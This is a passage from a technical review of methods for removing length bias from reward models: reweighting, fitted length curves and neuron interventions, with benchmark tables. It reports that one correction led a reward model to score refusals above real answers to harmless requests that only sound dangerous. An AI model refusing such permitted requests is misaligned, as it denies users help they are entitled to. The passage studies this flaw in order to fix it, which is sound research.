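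Averaged over five training runs of a Gemma 2 9B reward model, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. Accuracy over all RM-Bench splits barely moved, from 66.9% to 66.4%, and on RewardBench 2 it fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. The results by subject were far less even:

| Subject | Easy, before | Easy, after | Hard, before | Hard, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5% | 65.5% | 29.9% | 65.9% |
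| Code | 73.0% | 73.2% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Maths | 88.7% | 77.3% | 21.4% | 35.2% |
| Harmful requests | 99.1% | 92.8% | 96.9% | 99.8% |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 96.3% | 52.2% | 74.9% | 89.1% |

The length bias disappeared in chat, stayed the same in code, and reversed on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response to these requests is a real answer and the incorrect one is a refusal, which is usually shorter, so a reward model that penalizes length starts to score refusals above answers. Length balance therefore needs to be checked within each subject, because opposite biases can cancel out in an average.

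Wang and colleagues could trace this failure because each weight belongs to a specific pair. They found 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal, with an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting those weights to 1 raised Easy accuracy on the harmless requests from 52.2% to 83.0% and kept the overall gain on Hard. A finer target, with separate losses for each subject, also preserved accuracy on these requests, but it gained less on Hard (10.2 points) and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

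### What the length-only baseline shows

The patterning weights had a correlation of −0.23 with the difference in length between the chosen and rejected answers. To find out whether length alone would do the job, the researchers built weights from the difference in word count and trained another reward model. These are single runs:

| Training pairs | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
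| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Patterning | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% | 72.5% |
| Length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% | 64.6% |

Reweighting by length reversed the bias, since the model now did better on Hard than on Easy. It also lowered the model's RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Like R-DPO's penalty, weights based only on length can't distinguish padding from a needed explanation.

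However, the baseline was extreme. Wang and colleagues set its weights to

ρ = 0.966 − (0.563/0.228) · ζ ≈ 0.97 − 2.47ζ

where ζ is how many standard deviations the pair's length difference lies above the average. They applied this to pairs within one standard deviation and gave all others a weight of 1. Under the formula, the weight turns negative at ζ = 0.39, so a pair with only a moderately longer chosen answer has its labels swapped. At ζ = 1 the swapped pair counts 1.5 times. An ordinary regression of the patterning weights on ζ would have a slope of −0.13, about one nineteenth as steep.

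The result shows that a crude, strong correction for length does harm, but not that a gentler one would fail. Wang and colleagues say that a different strength might give a stable trade-off. A fair comparison would tune the length-only weights as carefully as they tuned the patterning target.

Patterning has other weaknesses. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. The theory covers small changes in the weights, but theirs were large, so it indicates which direction to change them without guaranteeing the result. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors. The resulting weights can be reused for other models, though mainly related ones. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 on Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1 8B.

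### Subtracting a fitted length curve

Repairs after training are much cheaper. Huang and colleagues' calibration method from 2024 treats a reward as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length, then subtracts an estimate of the bias:

r_corrected(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(|y|)

It estimates b by locally weighted regression. In the standard form of that technique, one finds b at a length L by fitting a straight line to the scored answers, with those closest to L counting most:

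b(L) = a, where a and c minimise Σᵢ K(|yᵢ| − L) · [rᵢ − a − c(|yᵢ| − L)]²

The weight K shrinks as the lengths get further apart. Repeating the fit at every length produces a curve. The method needs scored answers but no preference labels or retraining.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tested it and a fixed penalty of 0.001 points per character on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX.

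| Reward model | RewardBench, longer chosen | RewardBench, shorter chosen | RM-Bench, Easy | RM-Bench, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, fixed penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM, local regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, fixed penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, local regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |

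Local regression left GRM with almost no length bias on RM-Bench. With FsfairX, it left a bias towards longer answers on RewardBench but created a strong bias against elaborate ones on RM-Bench. The simpler fixed penalty gave FsfairX a higher overall RM-Bench score than local regression did (73.0% compared with 71.3%), so a more flexible correction is not always better.

One possible reason is that the curve mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose essay prompts get long answers that score 3 on average and factual questions get short answers that score 1. Fitting the curve assigns the whole 2-point difference to length. If lengthening an answer to a given prompt by the same amount adds only 0.5 points, the correction subtracts 1.5 points too many from the longer version.

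### Replacing the activity of selected neurons

The same 2026 paper proposes correcting length bias inside the reward model. Its researchers recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of each of 500 RewardBench examples and calculated its rank correlation with length. They selected the neurons with the highest and lowest correlations and, whenever the model scored a new answer, replaced each one's activity with its median from those examples. They did the same for the paper's four other surface features, replacing 1.7% of GRM's neurons and 0.085% of FsfairX's across all five. Most of the selected neurons were in early layers, which suggests that the models detect such features before they have done much to process meaning.

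The method maintained accuracy on the longer-chosen RewardBench pairs, but raised it by only 0.1 points on the shorter-chosen ones for either model. FsfairX's accuracy on Hard fell slightly, from 49.8% to 49.0%. The paper presents the method as avoiding the trade-off between the two kinds of pair, but FsfairX avoided it largely because its length preference remained. When the researchers used FsfairX to label new preference data, it chose the longer answer in 63.2% of pairs before the intervention and 63.4% after it. Local regression lowered that share to 41.7%.

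They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on labels from each version of FsfairX:

| Labels from | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Local regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neuron intervention | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

The neuron intervention slightly improved both the raw and length-controlled win rates and barely changed answer length. The two length corrections shortened answers by about a fifth, which lowered the raw win rate but raised the length-controlled one much more. They were the better fixes here if the main goal is to remove length bias.

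A neuron whose activity rises with length may not cause the score to rise with length, and other neurons can carry the same information. The choice of neurons also depended on 500 examples and a search over settings for each feature, so it may not suit other data.

### Extrapolation after a repair

None of these experiments tested whether a repair improves extrapolation. Shen and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and the neuron-intervention paper trained language models with repaired rewards but did not extrapolate the weights. Wang and colleagues trained only reward models, as did Ng and colleagues.

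Zhao and colleagues' DPO runs would be a good place to start because their models differed only in which reward model labeled the training data. All began from the same SFT model and used the same 8,000 prompts and answer pairs. Applying ExPO to the model trained on ordinary labels and to the one trained on FiMi-RM's labels would therefore be a cleaner test than the length-sorted runs. If length bias limits extrapolation, the model trained on FiMi-RM's labels should gain more in length-controlled win rate. The test should include checkpoints from early in training, when ExPO has more room to improve the model.
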